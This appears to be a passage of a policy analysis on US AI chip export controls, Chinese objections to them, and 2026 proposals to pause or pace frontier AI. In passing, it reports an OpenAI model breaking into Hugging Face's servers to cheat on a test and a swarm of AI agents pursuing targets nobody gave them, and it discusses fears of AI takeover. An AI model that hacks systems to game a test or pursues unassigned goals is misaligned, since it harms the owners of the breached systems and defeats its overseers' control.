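| What the other classes receive | Civilian nuclear technology and some assurance about their neighbours | A quota for the middle group and almost nothing for the bottom one |
| How a country moves up | Only if the members amend the treaty | By American decision |
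| China's place | Top | Bottom |

The Diffusion Rule gave countries below the top tier less say than the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. The United States did not ask for their consent and promised nothing about its own AI in return. But the treaty forbids most of its members to have nuclear weapons, whereas the rule denied China one means of building frontier models and left it free to find others. Countries in the middle tier had something closer to the treaty's bargain, because they could get more of the technology by accepting American conditions.

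The treaty gave its privileges to countries that had already tested a bomb, including China, but the Bureau grouped countries under the Diffusion Rule by how far Washington trusted them. This put China, the second most capable AI country, in the same group as Haiti and the Central African Republic. If the rule had instead recognized countries that had already built a frontier model, China would again have had a strong claim to the top class.

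### Chips for sale, models withdrawn

In January 2026, the United States loosened its policy on direct chip sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review, and capped sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, cites a Reuters report that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. The total would be up to about 750,000 chips, roughly fifteen times the standard quota for a middle-group country under the abandoned rule.

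By late May Nvidia had not delivered any of the chips. Trump said China had chosen not to approve the purchases because it wanted to develop its own. The Fudan centre blames the American conditions. Under them, Washington takes a share of the revenue and the chips pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering. Both explanations may be right, but the conditions concern the chips' price and security, so China cannot call them a simple denial of access.

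The order of June 12, 2026, controlled the use of finished models by cutting off everyone except US nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), an opinion article published in China Daily two weeks later, compared the order to Cold War tactics and called it "both naive and futile" to restrict AI with outdated export controls. There was some evidence for this, because Anthropic could not practically check every user's nationality and took both models offline everywhere.

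The order did not single out China, since users in London lost access on the same terms as users in Shanghai. It therefore fits a charge of national monopoly better than a charge of containing China. But Americans lost the models too, so in practice the order did not create a national monopoly.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip may still rent one in a foreign data centre. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule to prevent this, effective three days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know the centre will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies with headquarters or parents in China or another embargoed country. By the conversion used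 for the old quotas, that is only about 760 chips. Linked data centres count as one, and those already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was meant to stop customers from getting around restrictions on chip shipments by using the same chips remotely. This reasoning is consistent, since an engineer can train a model on a computer in another country. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users, so officials tried to separate some ordinary business from the training of advanced models.

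The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau thinks chips are likely to be diverted to China. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. A Malaysian-owned data centre may therefore need a licence for chips that an American-owned competitor in Malaysia can import without one. The Trump administration had criticized Biden eighteen months earlier for giving friendly countries second-tier status, and it has now put five of them in a separate tier. But the same rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the licence requirement for model weights, so the Chinese complaint about "model parameters" no longer applies to American law.

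Guo replied on November 17 that the rule was "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction and unjustifiably suppressed China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead but also asked to return to consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

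### The dispute over distillation

Companies can also make up for scarce chips through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This can save much of the computing power and research that the stronger model required. In a memorandum in the spring of 2026, the White House accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models. The accusation became more specific after July 16, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and American officials threatened sanctions.

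On July 27 China's Ministry of Commerce said there was no evidence for the charge and called it a double standard, saying many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It added that nearly 200 American startups had urged their government not to cut off their access to open Chinese models. The ministry's denial is roughly consistent with its defence of distillation, since a company can distil some models without stealing from others. But the ministry did not explain how Moonshot had trained Kimi K3.

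On September 8, three American security agencies repeated the accusation in an advisory that recommended defences to American companies. The next day China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) made its complaint about a "monopoly on computing power" and defended distillation more openly. The ministry called the technique neutral and said it helped close development gaps. It also accused American AI companies of abusing their market position by putting broad geographic restrictions in their user agreements, and accused the security agencies of tying private commercial interests to national security.

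The charge of a double standard is only partly convincing. Many Chinese models are open-source, so an American company that learns from one is usually doing what its developer allows. American developers keep their best models closed and restrict who may use them. The ministry is more convincing when it questions whether those terms are fair, an objection that resembles Chang's complaint about rich countries and patent law. If American companies distil other models when it suits them, it is harder for their government to call the practice theft.

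The September statement also explains why the ministry connects distillation with chips. A company short of computing power has more reason to learn from someone else's model. If Washington restricts chips and then distillation, their most obvious substitute, each restriction makes the other more effective. The advisory, however, was not binding.

In October the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. China's commerce ministry opposed this too, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The order deprives Chinese companies of customers, but not of any means of building models.

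### Why Chinese critics see one system

In *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (Guancha.cn, 2026), Cai Cuihong, a professor of American studies at Fudan University, argues that three successive administrations have based their policy on the premise that China is America's most important competitor in AI. In her account, the first Trump administration restricted particular companies such as Huawei. The Biden administration controlled the whole chain from chip design to model training, and the second Trump administration also wants the rest of the world to adopt American AI. Biden's officials promised a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies, but she says the controls kept spreading to more of them.

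This is a reasonable reading of the export controls, but it is less accurate for the 2023 reporting duty, which did not limit what China could buy. Cai rightly says that Trump's repeal of some of Biden's executive orders did not relax the competition with China. But the repeal shows that the policies had different purposes, because Trump could drop a safety duty on American companies and keep the restrictions on Chinese ones.

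Still, the two kinds of rule overlap considerably. The same department handled chip licences and the short-lived licence for model weights, and it borrowed the 10^26 figure from the safety order. The US justified both kinds of rule by the danger of AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. A reader in Beijing could easily suspect that developers would eventually need permission to cross a threshold that at first only required reporting, and the Diffusion Rule gave that suspicion some support.

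### A non-proliferation treaty for chips

In a paper written in September 2024 and posted online in July 2025, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge University, proposed a Secure Chips Agreement, which he describes as a Non-Proliferation Treaty for AI. An international AI agency would set safety rules and check that countries followed them. Members of the agreement would then refuse to export large quantities of the best chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant.

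To enforce this, the members would first give every advanced chip a unique number and record its owner. Auditors would then check the chain of custody. Later chips might contain hardware that could confirm their location or let someone disable them remotely. The proposal is modelled on the safeguards rule for nuclear exports in Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Belfield thinks chips would be easier to control than nuclear equipment because a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate their production. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a country could not escape the agreement for long by stockpiling them.

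In two respects the agreement would be fairer than the treaty it imitates. Access would depend on a country's conduct, so no past cut-off date would exclude anyone permanently, and the leading countries would have to accept the agency's safety rules too. But Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies without China, partly because China objects to the existing chip controls. His paper also proposes that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training runs together. China's rivals would then write the rules, judge whether China met them and build the most capable models. The charge of kicking away the ladder fits that arrangement better than it fits the reporting duty or even the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which at least recognized China as a nuclear-weapon state.

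Belfield admits that critics may see "an unfair divide" between countries that are allowed a dangerous capability and countries that are not, and he expects importers such as Saudi Arabia to resent it. He answers that the present controls already deny China the best chips, while his agreement would offer a way to regain access. That would improve on current policy, but China has never accepted current policy as the starting point. The threat to withhold chips also loses force as China makes its own. Belfield thought chip independence was years or even decades away, but according to the Fudan centre, Chinese companies already supplied more than 41% of the AI accelerator chips shipped in China in 2025, though that figure counts chips without measuring their quality.

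### The American security case

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the Diffusion Rule, opens by citing American intelligence assessments that advanced models could improve military and intelligence systems, support powerful cyberattacks, assist mass surveillance and help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction. For example, a model trained on chemical or biological data could guide an amateur through the steps of making a weapon and help when something went wrong. A government that believes this has a good reason to control the computers used to train such models.

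There is also a case for controlling the models themselves, since someone who steals a model's weights no longer needs the chips to train it. The Diffusion Rule therefore set security standards for storing closed models abroad. These would have protected against criminals as well as governments, and would have been useful whichever country was ahead.

The danger that amateurs will use AI to make weapons does not by itself justify treating countries differently, because a model that can help them is also dangerous in an American company's hands unless the company has good safeguards. The military argument is more specific to China, but Beijing is least likely to accept it because it treats Chinese military strength as a danger that American military strength should counter. Country quotas need another justification. Poland was not a military threat to the United States, so officials had to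 argue that chips sent there might end up elsewhere.

### Whether the controls have slowed China

Belfield judged in 2024 that the controls had mostly succeeded in limiting China's ability to buy or build high-end chips. They may not have limited Chinese models to the same extent. The Fudan centre cites a gap of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models in March 2026 on Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences. It also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying in January that leading Chinese models were only months behind.

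Cai concludes that the controls failed to keep Chinese models from approaching the frontier, though she notes that Kimi K3's developers admit it still trails the strongest closed American models. She does not share Hu's confidence that pressure makes China stronger. She thinks it raises costs at first and may encourage substitutes later, but could entrench the gap if Chinese companies merely duplicate each other's work or produce inferior replacements.

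American supporters of the controls interpret the small gap differently. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that Chinese laboratories could stay close by exploiting loopholes, renting chips abroad and distilling American models. If that is right, the controls are sound but too easy to evade, and the November rule was the obvious next step. If Chinese engineers have mainly found ways to do more with fewer chips, preventing evasion will achieve less. The size of the gap doesn't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows how large it would have been without the controls. China may well have come closer to the frontier since 2022 but advanced more slowly than it would have with unlimited chips.

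### Chinese charges and the texts of the rules

The charge of long-arm jurisdiction accurately describes the November rule, which can apply to chips shipped between two foreign countries and to American chips inside foreign-made products. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also warns that countries which tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status under American export controls. Guo's word "coercion" is not much of an exaggeration for such a warning.

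The same document supports much of the charge that Washington wants to hold back Chinese AI as such. Its stated aim is to undermine the ability of companies from China and other embargoed countries to train advanced models with American chips. The restriction covers civilian companies, even if they can show that a model has no military use. American officials would answer that a distinction between civilian and military models is impossible to enforce. That may be true, but without the distinction, the rule suppresses commercial development by design.

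Guo's claim about developing countries in general is much weaker. Under the Diffusion Rule, most of them could have bought tens of thousands of advanced chips, far more than many were likely to want soon. They had better grounds to complain that the best-placed companies were American. Trusted companies from the top group of countries could build data centres in most of the world, but they had to keep at least 75% of their advanced chips within that group, and American companies had to keep half in the United States. The White House said one purpose of this arrangement was "keeping frontier training at home".

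The US wish to stay ahead is plain in the law, though "monopoly" is too strong a word for a system that let 18 allies buy without limit. The opening of the Diffusion Rule quotes the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which national security "requires that the United States maintain its leadership" in science, technology and manufacturing. Chinese commentators want Americans to distinguish real security threats from mere competition, but American officials don't need to do so under this statute, because it counts losing the lead as a security threat.

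## Chinese responses to proposals for an AI pause, 2023–2026

A pause is harder to describe as kicking away the ladder than chip controls are, because it would stop the American companies that lead the field. Five prominent American proposals for slowing AI appeared between 2023 and 2026. Their terms were very different, and Chinese critics attacked some much more fiercely than others.

The first proposal was the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023. It asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. A limit that applied to everyone would have done Chinese companies little harm, because their models trailed GPT-4 and they could have spent the six months catching up. Chinese scientists have also signed public warnings about AI. Researchers at Fudan University, writing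 in 2026, mention the letter's 30,000 signatures without criticizing it, and fault Amodei for not signing it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a pause "made little sense back then" because the models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone effectively, so researchers would have learned little from studying them about how to control dangerous AI. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic was behind OpenAI in 2023 and ahead by 2026, and rivals will naturally suspect a company that comes to favor a slowdown after taking the lead.

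### Anthropic's June report and the Fudan analysis

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors with less and less human help. The company thought this could happen within two years. As evidence, it disclosed that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its own software in May 2026, up from single digits before early 2025. Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to act together, under the same conditions and with effective verification, so both the United States and China would have to take part.

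Five researchers at Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance published their analysis on June 17. They raise several kinds of objections, only one of which is plainly a charge of kicking away the ladder.

| Objection | Is it a ladder-kicking charge? |
|---|---|
| Nobody can verify a pause | No, it concerns feasibility |
| Models change too fast, and too many people develop them | No, it concerns feasibility |
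| Anthropic exaggerates the danger | In part, because it attacks the safety justification |
| The proposal helped Anthropic's stock market listing | In part, because it concerns the proposer's motive |
| A pause would raise barriers to newcomers | Yes, but the victims are companies |
| Anthropic works with American security agencies | Not by itself, since it concerns partiality |

The researchers focus mostly on verification. Inspectors can look at missile silos and weapons plants, but a company can train a model inside a private data centre, and outsiders can hardly detect a better algorithm. Anthropic had conceded that AI would be harder to verify than nuclear weapons. The researchers add that there is no agreed standard or independent inspectorate. They also point out that on May 1 the US Defense Department agreed with eight technology companies to use their AI on classified networks,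 where outsiders can see even less. This last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because running a finished model on a classified network is different from training a new one there.

Anthropic had cited the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles as a precedent for verification. The researchers reply that missiles changed slowly, while AI companies update their models every few months or weeks, so the technology could pass through several generations before negotiators finished. They also expect thousands of startups, university laboratories and open-source developers to escape any pause. But Anthropic proposed to bind only the well-resourced laboratories at the frontier, and few organizations can afford to train frontier models, so this would be a good objection only to a broader ban, such as one on all AI research.

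These difficulties are serious, but they are hard to reconcile with the ladder-kicking charge, because a pause that nobody can enforce cannot hold China down. It would mainly hurt whichever side kept its word. American officials have the same worry about China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on September 8 that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank.

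The researchers borrow from Western skeptics in assessing the danger itself. Gary Marcus, an American AI specialist, called Anthropic's report a "bait and switch" because its evidence showed programmers working faster with AI tools under human supervision, which is far from AI improving itself. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thought current language models lacked the understanding of the physical world that self-improvement would require. If they are right, the safety justification for a pause fails, whoever proposes it. Their objection was stronger in June than later in the year, after AI agents had broken into real companies' systems.

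The commercial argument starts from the timing of the report, which closely followed Anthropic's stock market filing. A week before the filing, the company had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. The researchers think investors were paying partly for Anthropic's reputation for safety, and note that the company expressed only a vague willingness to slow its own development. But investors value such a company largely for the models it has yet to build, so a real pause would probably have lowered its valuation. The timing looks cynical only if Anthropic expected nobody to accept the proposal, which is possible given how coolly the White House and the rest of the industry received it.

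The researchers devote one sentence to the ladder-kicking charge, citing unnamed analysts who say that a pause would immediately raise entry barriers for newcomers and so extend Anthropic's advantage. The effect would depend on the pause's design. Newcomers could catch up if only the frontier laboratories had to stop training, but requiring every developer to get a permit or pay for inspections would burden small companies most. The researchers do not claim that a pause would preserve the American lead over China. They come closest when they warn that a pause led by companies could become a tool of geopolitical competition and worsen the imbalance in global governance.

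Their last argument concerns Anthropic's work for the US government. In July 2025 Claude became the first frontier model authorized for use on the government's classified networks. Anthropic kept two restrictions, against mass surveillance of Americans and against fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused to drop them when the Defense Department asked in early 2026, and the government told its agencies to stop using the company's technology. Even so, the *Financial Times* reported on June 5, the day after the pause proposal, that Anthropic had sent six engineers to the National Security Agency to help it use the Mythos model and design offensive cyber operations.

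This is the researchers' best argument, because it holds whatever Anthropic's motives were. A pause in training would leave finished models in use. If every laboratory had stopped training that June, the agency would still have had Mythos. The Chinese government made a similar complaint in 1963 about the test ban, which stopped some nuclear tests but let the signatories keep making bombs. But the researchers overreach when they treat the quarrel with the Defense Department as part of Anthropic's branding. If working for the military and defying it both show bad faith, nothing the company does could count in its favour. Anthropic said in court that the government's measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

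The analysis ends with a joke that President Trump and his commerce secretary had perhaps read the pause proposal closely before they cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models on June 12. A safety warning could plausibly kick away the ladder in this way, if a company announces that its models are dangerous and its government responds by keeping them from everyone abroad.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

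In late July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". An OpenAI model had just broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a test. The letter proposed no limit, date or enforcement. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it, and the number of signatories passed 1,300.

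The letter was too vague to favour anyone, and Beijing was pursuing its own AI plans at the time. Hajdari (2026) reported in the Euronews article *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* that the Chinese government had shown no sign of wanting to slow down. On July 17 Xi Jinping had launched a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy, and had urged countries to embrace open-source AI.

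Hajdari also mentions that many Chinese laboratories lack the computing power for extensive safety training and have concentrated on raw capability. This could support a Chinese objection to pacing, because a rule requiring every developer to complete such training before building a stronger model would delay these laboratories more than their American competitors. American chip controls would add to the delay.

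Around the beginning of September, the state-affiliated account Yuyuantantian responded to American talk of getting China to restrict "AI models with dangerous capabilities". It called for distinguishing security threats from ordinary competition, and for Washington to first prove that any rules bound American companies equally. It said the US government should investigate Anthropic and subject it to outside audits.

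The Center for American Progress replies that Washington has already met most of this second condition. The Trump administration had created an unpublished licensing system that delayed the release of American models and exempted Chinese models with published weights. Illinois will also require independent audits from 2028. These measures are good evidence that American restraints did not apply only to China, but an unpublished system is unlikely to reassure a foreign government that wants to see the rules.

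### Why Amodei joined a slowdown to chip controls

Amodei's essay of September 12 set out three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately and unilaterally. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advanced. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He added that the steps need not happen in strict order and that pacing did not mean stopping model training.

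He said the matter was urgent because AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown a swarm of AI agents pursuing targets nobody had given them. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

The second step would require nothing of China, so on its own it would reduce the American lead. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a commentary that quotes the essay's passage on China, Amodei held that democracies could slow down only by the length of their lead. If they slowed by more, Chinese projects would overtake them. He therefore combined the slowdown with chip controls and other measures against China, including a crackdown on smuggling and on the use of data centres abroad.

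Suppose American companies lead by eight months. They can then spend up to eight months on extra safety work without falling behind. If chip controls delay Chinese companies by another ten months, the Americans can spend up to eighteen. In Amodei's plan, the controls make room for a longer slowdown, which is why he saw no contradiction between them. But Chinese companies would be delayed by ten months even if the Americans never used the time for safety.

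Amodei thought a Chinese lead would be dangerous for two reasons. He wrote that projects linked to the Communist Party would run the alignment risks (a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend) that American companies were "carefully preventing". He added that even if those projects avoided such risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. The first reason fits poorly with his own evidence, since the swarm that alarmed him was American and he acknowledged milder incidents at Anthropic. The second is a normal reason for a government to want a lead, but Beijing can say the same about American drones. Bauschard, who agrees that the United States cannot stop alone, adds that an overwhelming American lead might make China think it was running out of time to act, and so provoke the conflict the lead was supposed to prevent.

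Amodei's critics can also cite his statement in the essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Unlike his remark about widening the lead, this one concerns the slowdown itself, and it shows that keeping the lead was a condition of his support. It need not have been his purpose, since his fear of losing control of AI would be enough to explain the proposal. The difference may not matter much to a Chinese negotiator, because either way the offer excludes terms under which China catches up.

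### Beijing's reply

When a reporter asked about the essay on September 14, the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun warned against fearmongering. According to the fuller account in Qi's (2026) Global Times report, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, he also said that AI mattered to the well-being of all humanity and that all parties should promote its "open and inclusive development". He did not mention hegemony, monopoly or containment, perhaps because Xi was due to meet Trump ten days later.

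Some foreign reports made the official reply look harsher. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, wrote for The Next Web that China's commerce ministry had called the essay further proof of American technological hegemony. This is probably a mistake, because the ministry complained about hegemony on September 9, three days before the essay appeared, and the Associated Press connects its comments to the dispute over distillation.

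The Global Times editorial of September 13 was much harsher, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. The Decoder, a technology news site outside China, had used the same phrase for an earlier essay in which Amodei proposed that democracies share supply chains and deny them to adversaries. Beijing Daily's version of the editorial begins by saying that the September proposal looked like a call for "anti-involution" (反内卷), the Chinese government's term for curbing ruinous competition. Chinese readers would normally approve of that, so the writer had to persuade them that the appeal was a disguise.

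The editorial also warned that leaving China out of AI innovation would make trial and error much more costly and add to the "risks of loss of control", as The Straits Times quoted it. This is plausible, since engineers who don't share their failures are likely to repeat one another's. The claim that Amodei wanted to shut China out of global governance is less accurate, because he wrote that global pacing would require China's cooperation. But under his plan, companies in democratic countries could settle the standards before China joined the talks, much as the superpowers drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty without Beijing.

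The first Global Times report counted twelve mentions of China in the essay, and its three experts had different complaints. Xiang Ligang focused on China's position, saying that Amodei wanted both its cooperation and a wider lead over it. Liu Shaoshan and Xiao Qian mostly objected to Anthropic's commercial motives, and Liu added that talk of national security raises barriers to entry and increases an AI company's valuation.

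Qi's report two days later came closer to the full charge of kicking away the ladder. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, told her that leaders who find it harder to keep their lead want everyone else to slow down. He said American companies had watched Chinese models improve and wanted to keep them from narrowing the gap. Li Yong, the trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a story that capital tells to protect its interests, and a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge. Zhou Mi, of a research academy under the commerce ministry, attributed the debate to zero-sum thinking, saying that Americans expect others to treat them as they would treat others.

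Ma's version has the clearest logic, but he undermined it by predicting that no company would really slow down. If he was right, the proposal would not hold China back either, and all the harm would come from the chip controls. His prediction was also too sweeping. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused training on new models after the summer's hacking incidents, though they largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards. These pauses were brief and voluntary, so they are weak evidence that either company would accept a long one.

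Qi argued that Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse both want to contain China. She had some evidence of that aim. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because the country would lose its edge over China, Bessent wanted to stay ahead, and Amodei wanted to keep the lead while slowing down. But a slowdown and an all-out race would affect Chinese companies very differently. A critic who calls both containment is no longer judging the proposals by their effects, and Americans could answer the charge only by giving up their lead.

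Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute in the United States, put the practical problem better than most Chinese critics did. If Washington wants China to cooperate on frontier safety while restricting its access to frontier computing power, she asked the Associated Press, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Amodei could answer that both countries benefit if neither loses control of its models. That would give China a reason to make its own models safe, but no reason to accept a slower pace in addition to the chip controls.

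### The same charge from Americans

David Sacks had quarrelled with Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark in 2025, arguing that the company's safety advocacy was hurting American startups. After the June report, he said that Anthropic compared AI to nuclear weapons while continuing to build it, and that its real aim was to suppress cheaper open-source competitors. Fudan's researchers include his criticism in their analysis. Sacks's account of Anthropic's motive is almost the same as Xiao's, but he is defending American companies and does not want to help Chinese ones catch up. His agreement with Chinese critics therefore supports their view of the company, but not the claim that a pause is an American plot against China.

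In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition made AI more dangerous and that regulation could help. But he did not want Amodei to design the rules, even if Amodei's concern was genuine, because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Of the American objections, Karpf's is the most useful for judging the proposal because he separates the need for a limit from the question of who should write it.

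Other Western critics thought the plan would help China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump, who had dismissed the calls to slow down by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Critics therefore accused the same essay both of holding China down and of letting it win. The two complaints are compatible because they concern different halves of the plan. China would gain if American companies slowed alone, and it would lose if the chip controls worked. Which effect would be larger depends on how long the slowdown would last and how much the controls would delay Chinese companies.

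### The September summit and the November proposals

Xi's visit to the United States in late September produced a modest agreement on AI. Amodei (2026) applauded the White House in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Before the visit, the Center for American Progress had recommended such a channel as the first of five possible results, and had also hoped for an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat" and a working group on pacing. A hotline does not limit AI capabilities, so China could accept one and still object to a freeze, just as it later agreed to talk about nuclear risks without accepting a cap on its warheads.

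Amodei's second essay, published at the end of November, outlined American legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic had already adopted a 14-day version of the speed limit. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei had also disclosed a delay in the company's training, which counts against Ma's prediction that no company would slow down. OpenAI proposed its own plan for limits at about the same time.

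In June Anthropic had wanted the world to have the option of a pause, but in the essay Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He still favoured coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls in place.

These terms weaken the ladder-kicking charge in one respect, because American legislation would bind companies in the United States, including the leading ones, and leave Chinese laboratories free to catch up. But they strengthen the charge on intent, because Amodei says more bluntly than before that he wants China to come second and gives this as a reason for not stopping.

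Washington has also moved faster on the part of Amodei's plan that restrains China than on the part that limits American companies. The Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres on November 16, two months after he asked for action against the practice. Two weeks later he was still asking Congress for the limits on American companies, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

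## American plans for AI dominance as evidence of motive

The third step of the ladder-kicking argument is that whoever proposes a limit wants it to preserve the inequality. Chinese critics can support this with published American plans to stay ahead in AI, which came from a former OpenAI researcher, a congressional commission, the White House and Anthropic between 2024 and 2026. But most of these plans contain no limit on American AI, so they are weak evidence of why other Americans proposed a pause.

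### The American plans

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on safety at OpenAI until the company fired him in April 2024. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at practically every mental task. He thought AGI could arrive within a few years and that "the free world's very survival" depended on beating China's Communist Party to it. He called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and power and for the US government to take over the leading laboratories. Safety was one of his reasons for wanting a lead, and he titled one section "Maintaining a healthy lead will be decisive for safety". He also wanted to offer China a deal on non-proliferation, but only once it was clear that America would win. The government did not take over the laboratories, and Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*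 that it struck commercial deals and loosened export controls where Aschenbrenner had expected a security clampdown.

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* proposed that Congress fund multi-year contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and that the defence secretary give the AI industry's supplies a "DX rating", which moves orders to the front of the queue. The recommendation included no safety conditions. Anna Tong reported for Reuters that the commission had given no specific investment strategy, and Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the commission's evidence "threadbare". The USCC chapter found that the United States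 already led in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened by saying that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI. It called for removing regulatory barriers, building data centres faster, discouraging state AI laws and exporting American chips, models and standards as a package. Unlike the commission's proposal, it was government policy from the start, and President Trump signed executive orders on data centres and technology exports that month.

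On November 24, 2025, Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, which his administration also compared to the Manhattan Project. According to CSIS's *The Genesis Mission*, the mission aims to use AI to double American scientific productivity in ten years. Unlike the commission's project, it applies AI to research and does not set out to build AGI. The comparison with the bomb has some basis, however. Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* reports that the first challenges the Department of Energy published included weapons work.

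Anthropic published *2028* on May 14, 2026, the same month that Xi and Trump met in Beijing and agreed to start government talks on AI. *2028* describes two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and pulling away, and democracies set the rules. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and authoritarian governments shape the rules. To reach the first, Anthropic asked for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against distillation, and support for exports of American AI, which it thought might "lock in" the longer lead. Export promotion was already policy. One of the loopholes Anthropic named was access to foreign data centres, which the Commerce Department moved to close with its rule of November 16, 2026.

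Anthropic is the only organization that issued one of these plans and also proposed a pause. Its proposal came three weeks after its plan, on June 4. This is the best evidence for the Chinese suspicion about motive, though it concerns only one company.

### Chinese readings of the plans

*US Manhattan Project-style AI plan exposes its urge to maintain tech dominance* (Global Times, December 30, 2024) gave an early Chinese view of the commission's proposal. The writer, an unnamed expert at the China Center for Information Industry Development, a research institute under the industry ministry, listed maintaining American technological dominance as the project's first aim but treated the project mainly as a lesson. The expert described it as a "call to action" for other countries to put innovation first and said it showed the value of long-term planning and concentrated resources. Apart from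 the headline, the tone is closer to admiration than to protest.

In *America's Genesis Mission*, Li Yan (2025) read Trump's order as a response to China even though it named no country. Li directs technology and cybersecurity studies at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank with ties to the security ministry. Li called the Manhattan label "little more than a political rallying point". The original Manhattan Project solved a particular engineering problem in secret, Li argued, whereas AI advances in many places at once and no country can monopolize it. Li also doubted that Washington could sustain the programme while cutting research budgets, or persuade companies to share their data.

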